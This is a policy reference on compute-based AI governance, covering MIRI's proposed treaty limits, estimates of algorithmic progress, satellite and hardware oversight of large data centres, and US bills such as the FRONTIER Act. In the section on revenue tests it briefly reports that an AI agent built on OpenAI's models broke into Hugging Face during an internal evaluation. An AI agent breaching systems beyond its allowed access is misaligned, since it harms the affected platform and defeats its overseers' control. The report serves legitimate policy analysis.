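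Scher and colleagues close a loophole in current laws by counting operations both as performed and as 16-bit equivalents, then using the higher total, so a developer cannot shrink its total by lowering the precision. But their definition of a training run covers only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so it appears to exclude operations spent generating synthetic text, as the American state laws do.

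### Why the limit is below today's models, and how others chose theirs

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5×10^24, so the treaty would have banned both training runs. If Greenblatt's guess about Claude Mythos Preview is right, training that model took 1,000 times the treaty's limit.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous one. Because they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low, they chose 10^24 FLOP, a level at which they expect models trained with mid-2025 algorithms to be safe, with some room for better algorithms. They do not claim that every model above this limit is dangerous, and they describe their numbers as best guesses that need further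 study. They point out that governments have agreed to limits below their existing arsenals before, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

Other treaty proposals have much higher limits than MIRI's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which give thresholds: MIRI's, *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025). The last column below uses the earlier planning rate of 4.4×10^20 FLOP per second.

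| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Time for a gigawatt cluster to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 38 minutes |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | None given | 6 hours |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 26 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 26 days |

Only MIRI's proposal sets a numerical compute limit for post-training. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, however little compute they take. Miotti and colleagues also cap processing speed at 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre caps it at 10^20. If those caps apply to a whole site, a cluster of 500,000 GB300 chips, with a peak speed of 1.25×10^21 FLOP per second, would exceed both. The two-tier design is older than all these numerical limits. *An international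 treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, already had a "Moratorium Threshold" for a ban and a "Danger Threshold" for regulation.

A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have stopped few, if any, of the models released so far, but a 90-day run on a whole gigawatt site would use about three times that much compute. The ban's value therefore depends on how much gigawatt runs improve models. If they produce much better models, the ban would take effect just as training became more dangerous. If they don't, it would mostly prevent runs that developers had little reason to attempt, while better algorithms kept improving models below the limit. MIRI's lower limit would stop nearly all current frontier training in either case.

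### Who could lower the limits

Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the compute limit to compensate for better algorithms. MIRI's draft sets out a procedure for doing this. A technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to learn what a given amount of compute could now achieve. Its Director-General could change any threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it, and the Council's initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto.

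Scher and colleagues want consensus because it makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure. But it also lets one government block the reductions that better algorithms make necessary. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the limit would have to fall by about 9% a month to keep up, or by about 29% a month if the compute needed fell 60-fold a year.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

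Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance, finding how much training compute models needed to reach it at different dates, and fitting a trend. If one model needed 9×10^24 FLOP and another matched it a year later with 3×10^24, efficiency tripled in that year.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, a rate they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024). In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. The same month, MIRI estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute later developers need to match an existing model's capability.

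The trend depends on how performance is measured. A trend based on how well models predict text mostly reflects better pretraining, while one based on benchmark scores also includes gains from reinforcement learning. Much of that gain may happen only once, when developers adopt it, so a trend that includes the switch can overstate how fast progress will be afterward.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which models are compared. Unlike the first developer to reach a given level, one that is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, use methods others have published, and aim at a test it knows is passable. Researchers must estimate the compute of most closed models, and a threefold error in the estimate at either end of a one-year trend changes the annual rate threefold. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network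 design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a capability that some model already has, because regulators need to know how little compute others could use to reproduce it. The rate is probably too high for capabilities that no model has yet, which are the ones MIRI most wants to prevent. It might also slow under a treaty, since no stronger models would appear for others to learn from. A 60-fold annual rate is therefore a useful worst case for planning, but there is little reason to expect it to continue for years under a treaty.

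### Magic's claim of a fiftyfold saving

In September 2026 Magic reported that it had matched the pretraining loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute. The company says the run took around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost about $0.5 million. GPT-3 is usually estimated to have used 3.1×10^23 FLOP, so Magic's run would have taken about 1.6×10^23 and DeepSeek's about 8×10^24. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban DeepSeek's run, while Magic's would be small enough to qualify for approval. Magic's later run, which was ten times larger and cost about $4 million, would be just over the treaty's limit.

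Like Microsoft, Magic estimated its savings from a scaling curve fitted to its own runs and tested on text kept out of its training data. The saving relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro was 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Among the papers, it ranged from 21-fold in mathematics to 120-fold in computer science. Another AI model, Kimi K3, wrote the worked solutions, so that test may favour models trained on similar machine-written text. Magic also gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sport, so its headline figure does not apply to them.

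Another company, Fireworks, checked the loss figures for the open models, but no outsider has replicated Magic's own results or checked how much compute it used. Magic counts six operations per parameter per token, which leaves out any computation it spent on preparing data or failed experiments. The comparison measures the gap between two companies' recipes, not a yearly rate of improvement. Microsoft claims a 4- to 12-fold advantage over the same DeepSeek model. Magic interprets other companies' results as showing that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as the older Kimi K2. If most of Magic's figure is right, the best private recipes are well ahead of the open ones, and a regulator who judged a compute limit by open models would set it too high.

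The charts also show the returns to pretraining across four of Magic's own runs, labelled by order of magnitude from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP. On private code, the loss fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and then 0.194 bits per byte. The last step brought less than half the improvement of the one before, and the same happened on research papers and mathematics. Compute may not have grown by the same factor each time, which could explain some of the difference.

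### How far a limit of 10^24 would have to fall

If negotiators want the limit to hold capability constant as algorithms improve, the limit after *t* years must be 10^24 ÷ r^t, where r is the annual gain in efficiency. Over two years, the limit must fall by a factor of 9 if efficiency grows threefold a year, 36 if sixfold, and 3,600 if 60-fold.

| Gain per year | Limit after two years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Time until the limit falls to 10^22 |
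|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1×10^23 FLOP | 81 days | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 2.8×10^22 FLOP | 20 days | 2.6 years |
| 16× | 3.9×10^21 FLOP | 2.9 days | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 2.8×10^20 FLOP | 5 hours | 1.1 years |

The last column gives the date when the ban's limit falls to the level that MIRI now leaves unsupervised. It also shows how long a hundredfold safety margin lasts. If training a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms, a fixed limit of 10^24 would stay below the compute needed for 4.2 years at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress and for a little over a year at the fastest.

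The hardware limit would have to fall as well. Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that could go unmonitored, need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. To keep that two-year delay as the training limit fell, regulators would have to lower the hardware limit at the same rate. At threefold a year, the hardware limit would fall to fewer than two H100s after two years and to less than one after about two and a half. At sixfold a year, it would be less than half an H100 after two years. At 60-fold a year, it would by then be 0.4% of an H100, or about 4×10^12 FLOP per second, which ordinary gaming computers exceed.

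Scher and colleagues accept that a falling limit would eventually reach consumer computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor them, and they think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research as well as training.

### The research ban and the main objections

The treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, AI chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide which research governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Scher and colleagues argue that if governments limited only compute, developers could still reach the same capabilities through better algorithms. They worry about steady progress in algorithms and about sudden advances like the transformer, which would give regulators little warning. They also worry that an approach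 other than deep learning could succeed with much less compute.

The obvious objection is that the ban would hinder ordinary research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but reply that the ban can be narrow. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery would remain legal, and the technical body could permit runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars. But Magic attributes its gain to tens of changes in architecture, optimisation, training objective and data selection. Researchers in many fields make changes like these, and an improvement found while training a medical model may work just as well on a general one. A ban that stopped this steady progress would have to cover much of ordinary machine learning.

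Enforcing the research ban would also be difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and they think governments could keep track of a significant share of them through interviews and whistleblowers. They concede that a handful of people with common hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without attracting attention. Tracking researchers also gives governments a power they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

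The compute limits become harder to enforce as they fall, because smaller clusters can reach them and are harder to find. At the speed MIRI assumes, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, 1,000 would need 12 days and 100 would need about four months. If the limit had fallen to 2.8×10^22, those 100 chips would need little more than three days. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to be hard below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the limit drops. Scher and colleagues say that their 16-chip limit will be "challenging" to enforce, and their draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections to make up for this. The United States and China would also have to want the treaty, and Scher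 and colleagues accept that neither did in mid-2025.

A treaty based on chips also depends on dangerous AI continuing to need many of them. Scher and colleagues share this concern and cite reasoning models as an early sign of change. Their draft would let people keep running existing models. By the exchange rate corrected earlier from Ruiloba Portilla's data, a model trained at the strict limit could match one trained with about 5×10^25 FLOP if it made full use of 100 times as many tokens. Scher and colleagues respond that the treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, and that destroying chips would give more security but sacrifice the benefits of current AI. When they published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they again cautioned that advances in AI capabilities or methods could make it less effective.

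### What the gigawatt runs could change

Scher and colleagues oppose waiting for the results of gigawatt runs before agreeing to a treaty, though governments might reasonably prefer to wait. They argue that once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, which is much more intrusive. Their argument is strongest if scaling up pretraining still improves models, because the next large run could then produce such a model.

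The draft does not tie its limits to the returns to pretraining. Its suggested conditions for ending the halt include a years-long record of success in aligning AI with human intentions and strong controls on misuse. Evidence about scaling should still affect which parts of the treaty negotiators prioritize. Continued gains from larger runs would support a cap on total compute, and even the 10^27 proposals would then have an important effect. If post-training became the main source of progress, the 10^23 limit on improving existing models would need the most attention, and negotiators would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate training data. If algorithms became the main source, a cap without an effective research ban would last between one and four years at the rates in the table. If all returns fell, negotiators would have good reason to start with a higher limit,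 such as the 10^25 in *Building the Pause Button*.

The treaty's technical body could use measurements to decide how fast the limit should fall. Each year it could train a model with a fixed amount of compute, say 10^23 FLOP, using the best methods it knew, and compare the result with earlier models on the same tests and at the same inference budgets. If the new model matched one that had needed three times as much compute a year before, the limit would fall to a third of its previous level. The treaty could make each cut automatic unless both governments voted to stop it. But the body would have to collect the world's most efficient training methods in one place, and a leak would give them to the people the treaty is meant to stop.

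## Oversight of gigawatt data centres

A government that wants to enforce a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP, or a reporting threshold of 10^26, needs a way to check how developers use their chips. The largest data centres are the obvious place to start, because there are few of them and they are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to the computing hardware. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts.

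### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI estimates a site's power mostly from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the fans outside a building indicate how much power the chips inside can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

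Air-quality permits provide a separate check. American data centres normally need one for their diesel backup generators, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators, the number of buildings and the owner. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch found six sources that put each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

The method sometimes fails. Epoch once mistook one type of cooling unit for another at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which for Colossus 2 means between 890 and 1,740 megawatts. It estimates that its database covers about 45% of the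 world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Regulators also could not simply copy the work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch's public method does not explain in detail how to read the images, and SemiAnalysis sells its own tracking model privately.

An error of 1.4 matters little compared with the uncertainty about what the chips are doing. At 35% utilisation, the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 could put 3.7×10^27 FLOP into one model in 90 days, or they could spend those 90 days answering customers' questions and train nothing. Satellite images would look the same either way. A power meter would help a little, because large training runs draw high, steady power. However, Ansari notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate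 simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate.

Outsiders often don't know who is using a site. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns, but contracts for particular buildings are often secret. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also notes that an operator may divide a site among several users or run many jobs on it at once.

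### Final runs take a small share of research compute

Epoch's estimates suggest that the final training run, which compute thresholds mostly measure, takes a minority of a developer's research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

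The 9.6% is a rough estimate. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors before the year was over, then estimated the cost of each model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, so GPT-4.5 alone could account for anything from 3% to 24% of the budget. The extremes are unlikely, since all three assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the true share could easily be 5% or 15%.

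Denain and Wu did the same analysis for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one product, the Hailuo 02 video model, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether companies that follow the leaders spend a higher share on final runs, as might be expected if they need fewer experiments.

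These are all shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of FLOP is probably higher. Even so, a law that covers only final runs probably misses most of the computation developers use to improve their models.

More recent figures separate research from serving customers but don't isolate final runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between them. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the company's compute. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic's filing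 describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so its training need not happen in any particular building.

If reinforcement learning, experiments and synthetic data become more important, developers will still want gigawatt sites, because those jobs also need chips, though they are less likely to appear as one long run. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

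### The proposed measures and how ready they are

Ansari sorts twenty hardware measures into four grades. "Currently deployable" measures exist as working systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" measures need engineering but no fundamental research. Measures that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table applies his grades to the five main types of oversight, and its last column gives this reference's own judgement.

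| Measure | What an inspector learns | Ansari's grade | Dependence on pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips, and where they should be | Near-term | None |
| Cloud reporting | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Billing records deployable; customer identity checks near-term | Low for reports on clusters, high for reports on single long jobs |
| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is, or how many operations it has performed | Software location checks near-term; metering requires R&D | Low, until someone has to assign the operations to a model |
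| Inspections | What hardware is on site | Deployable | Low |
| Checks on declared workloads | Whether a training run matches the developer's account of it | Requires R&D | High |

A chip registry would give every advanced chip a unique ID and record its owners from manufacture to disposal. Seven of the eight treaty and verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. A registry would work the same way whatever the chips were computing. Smuggling is the main difficulty. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A registry would show where those servers were supposed to be, but physical inspections would still be needed to confirm it.

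Cloud companies already record the chips, hours and network capacity that each customer uses, because they bill for them. The US executive order of 2023 built on this by requiring reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 40,000 GB300 chips in 16-bit arithmetic. A rule of that kind applies to the cluster, regardless of whether pretraining still yields worthwhile gains. Some researchers propose instead that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a training threshold, which would work well only if the threshold is well chosen.

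Cloud reporting would cover OpenAI and Anthropic well, since Epoch finds that they rent nearly all their hardware. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own theirs, so they would be reporting on themselves.

Software can also help identify a job from its pattern of power and network use. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests. At a busy site, however, most of the jobs flagged at that accuracy could be false alarms. If an operator ran 1,000 jobs, 20 of them large training runs, a classifier that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 19 of the runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it consists of a model generating attempts, and the resulting hardware activity resembles serving customers.

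On-chip mechanisms range from simple to very ambitious. A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a known server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would cost under $1 million over several years. Metering, in which the chip keeps a trustworthy count of its own operations, is much further off. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop proper meters and another four years to install enough of them.

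Inspections need no new technology, and inspectors have decades of practice from nuclear agreements. But inspections are labour-intensive, and a visit reveals much more about the machines than about what they are running. Inspectors would therefore ask the developer to declare what it ran and then check a sample. In the published protocols, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data, and the inspector repeats a few stretches of training on a trusted cluster to see whether the results match. This suits pretraining, where the text and its order can stay fixed. Reinforcement learning is likely to be harder to repeat because each attempt depends partly on chance and often on outside software, so inspectors would also need logs of the attempts and their scores.

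Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than Ansari about known sites. They think existing measures are technically sufficient there, because an inspector can cut the power to the whole building as a last resort. Ansari is concerned that the measures a treaty needs most are the least mature. Both can be right, since a shutdown proves that nobody is training a model but does not help at a site that must keep serving millions of people.

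### One site under the four outcomes

Consider a site the size of Colossus 2, with 550,000 chips, whose operator lets inspectors in after 90 days.

If pretraining keeps yielding gains, a developer might use 330,000 of the chips for the whole of one run. At 35% utilisation, the run would take 2.2×10^27 FLOP. If the developer declared only 10^27, chip-hours and power bills would not expose the error, because the same hardware running at 16% utilisation would produce the declared total, and Reflection's pretraining of Beam ran at only 18%. The inspector would need a measured rate of operations from a sample of chips. The inspector could also calculate the total from the model's active parameters and token count, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

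The second outcome, in which post-training takes over, makes even an honest compute total uncertain. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning runs at 5% to 20% utilisation in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Across that range, a developer that used 100,000 chips for 60 days of reinforcement learning would have used between 1.3×10^25 and 2.6×10^26 FLOP, so chip-hours alone would not show whether the run passed California's threshold. Other chips at the site might be generating synthetic data for the next model, and the base model might have come from another state. The inspector would need a record of which jobs contributed to which model, and that record would have to follow the model between sites.

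Better algorithms would make a job's size a poor guide to its importance. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 1% of the chips for 24 days, so the site could run a hundred of them at once. An inspector who asked to see the largest job might well miss the one that mattered most. The useful evidence would be the developer's internal test results, a list of the models it had trained, and interviews with researchers. The number of chips would still limit how many experiments the developer could run, but inspectors could learn little from it about what those experiments had achieved.

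If all returns to larger training runs fall, the operator will probably rent out more of the site or use it to serve customers. Inspectors could then visit rarely, but they would need to know who the tenants were and to be told in advance if a tenant planned to use, say, a third of the chips for a single job.

Job-scheduling logs would help in all four cases. Large sites use scheduling software to assign chips to jobs, and its logs record who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. Governments could require operators to keep these logs for several years without first settling whether pretraining is still worthwhile. An operator could falsify a log, so inspectors would have to compare it with billing and power records, but Ansari already considers that kind of data collection deployable.

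### Smaller sites and the chip supply

All of this assumes the important training happens at sites a regulator knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but are much less reliable below that. They caution that the figure comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Ten megawatts is about 1% of a gigawatt site's power. Better algorithms would let developers do more training at sites below that size.

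Developers may also learn to spread one run over many sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier, but he thinks that if they do, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Satellite images, power data and inspections of the biggest buildings would then lose the most value.

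Even if owners scatter their chips widely, the chip supply remains concentrated. Besides TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines, Koopmanschap and Barten point to two further bottlenecks: TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at these companies could record every new chip before anyone could hide it. China is the most likely source of an independent supply, but it is some way behind. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's.

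This reply is persuasive for future chips but less so for existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have known owners. They expect that governments could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning project, today's chips will provide only 1.5% of total compute in three years. But they will be as fast as they are now, and better algorithms will let their owners do more with them. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a registry would also have to cover many owners who train no frontier models.

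A registry is worth starting early, whatever the gigawatt runs show. It is most valuable if algorithms become the main driver of AI progress, because it depends less than other measures on the size of any site.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories want the US government to back an international project to build the technical and institutional means of controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Hardly anyone from SpaceXAI, which owns the largest site, seems to have signed.

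They reason that AI systems may soon do much of the research that produces better AI systems, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identifies competition as the obstacle, since a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind. Anthropic appears to agree. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's position as accepting outside evaluators in its offices without waiting for other labs, but slowing down only if the whole industry does. In September, the legislators who wrote three state laws on frontier AI urged the labs to coordinate directly, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

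The statement mentions neither chips nor data centres, but an agreement to slow down would be hard to trust without some oversight of them. According to Fortune (2026), the companies would need a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and that everyone was following the same rules. A FLOP limit on final runs would be a poor fit because it would miss automated research, which consists of experiments and of AI agents writing and testing code. This work falls within the roughly 90% of OpenAI's research compute that did not go to final runs in 2024. Verifying a slowdown would require finding out how much of each company's compute goes to research and how much to customers.

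Hardware evidence can't easily show whether an agent is working for the company's own researchers or for a paying customer, because both may use the same model on the same chips. Billing records and evaluators with access to the company's internal systems would help. An agreement among American companies could probably rely on these, although Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, expects antitrust problems. His colleague Jason Wolfe would start with more domestic transparency about training, internal use and the pace of progress, while building the capacity for international verification.

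An agreement with China would need much more, because neither government would trust billing records from the other's companies. Proofs of training and on-chip meters could replace that trust, but Ansari says they still require research. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address how the two countries would check each other's enforcement. The signatories are in effect asking Washington to help pay for this missing work before it is needed.

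How much oversight an agreement needs depends on how much larger pretraining runs improve models. If larger runs keep producing the best models, governments could slow progress at the frontier by delaying the few largest runs, and inspectors could check compliance at perhaps a few dozen sites. If the gains come from reinforcement learning and experiments, governments would have to cap each company's total research compute, and inspectors would need the job records of every site where the company owns or rents chips.

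## Legal triggers based on company size or tested capability

A government that caps a company's total research compute is already regulating the company instead of its models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes building frontier AI law around companies from the start. It includes a sample clause covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to use classified tests of cyber capability, rather than compute, to decide which models need special handling. Neither approach relies on returns to pretraining, but each misses developers that the other could catch.

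### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

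They also list questions about counting compute that legislators would have to settle. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute that runs it count as training compute? Automated research raises a harder problem, because a company might use a covered model to discover a much better network design, then train a successor with that design below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the successor is covered too, and whether human help with the discovery changes the answer. A spending test avoids these questions, because the company pays for failed runs and experiments along with everything else.

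Some dangers also come from a company's conduct or a combination of its models, rather than from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose conduct can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products rarely become riskier after shipping. The comparison with banks fits models that a company runs on its own servers, but it fits open-weight models badly because the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw them.

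The sample clause would need more work. It covers research aimed at broad abilities "comparable to or surpassing" those of a typical human, so companies could argue about how much of their budget counts. It also does not combine the spending of affiliated companies, although Ball and Ramakrishnan say a law could target closely related groups.

### Revenue tests

American legislators have mostly used company size to narrow a compute threshold. California's $500 million revenue test only adds duties for developers already past the 10^26 compute threshold. Utah's HB 286 used the same combination, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

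A revenue threshold takes effect late, because a company earns nothing from a model until it sells access. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a House bill that would cover a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year. A new system would therefore be exempt until the year after its sales reached that level. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the agent was using an unreleased model in an internal evaluation, and the bill covers neither unreleased systems nor incidents during structured tests.

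Revenue tests also miss companies funded by investors rather than sales. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a Canary Institute post, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), was last reported to be worth $32 billion and has published almost nothing about its work. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, had this gap because it set a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

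Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal for federal charters would cover SSI, because it would require every AI company valued at $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress before doing business. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her framework doesn't define "AI company".

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that grew out of the June draft, combines compute with company size. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and sorts developers into three tiers. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

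| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report when it deploys a frontier model; incident reports |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

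The government would license the verifiers, but developers would not need a licence to train or release a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, which the Secretary could renew only on a new finding.

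The large tier's $1 billion threshold averages $333 million a year, a third of the threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause. The bill counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, so it includes the experiments that a FLOP count for one model leaves out. The Canary Institute expects about five companies in the top tier.

But the money tests apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, for example, probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to pretrain. If Microsoft had trained nothing larger, it would have been outside all three tiers, despite its revenue, until reinforcement learning took the model past 10^26.

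The "Ilya loophole" is also only partly closed. A company with no revenue that spent $3 billion and trained a model with 3×10^26 FLOP would fall in the lowest tier, because the large tier requires both revenue and spending. As long as it released nothing, it would only have to file incident reports. Anthropic's proposed federal rules would avoid this by covering any company above either a revenue or a research-budget threshold.

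Another gap is the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The bill's compute count includes any "other substantial modification" of a model, but the bill defines that phrase as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. Under the bill, the official must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances usually call for a lower compute threshold. If a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, the official would have to consider the problem but could not lower the threshold to cover the model. The Canary Institute plans to ask the sponsors to allow reductions in the compute threshold.

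As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States therefore probably could not regulate the models that the federal threshold missed.
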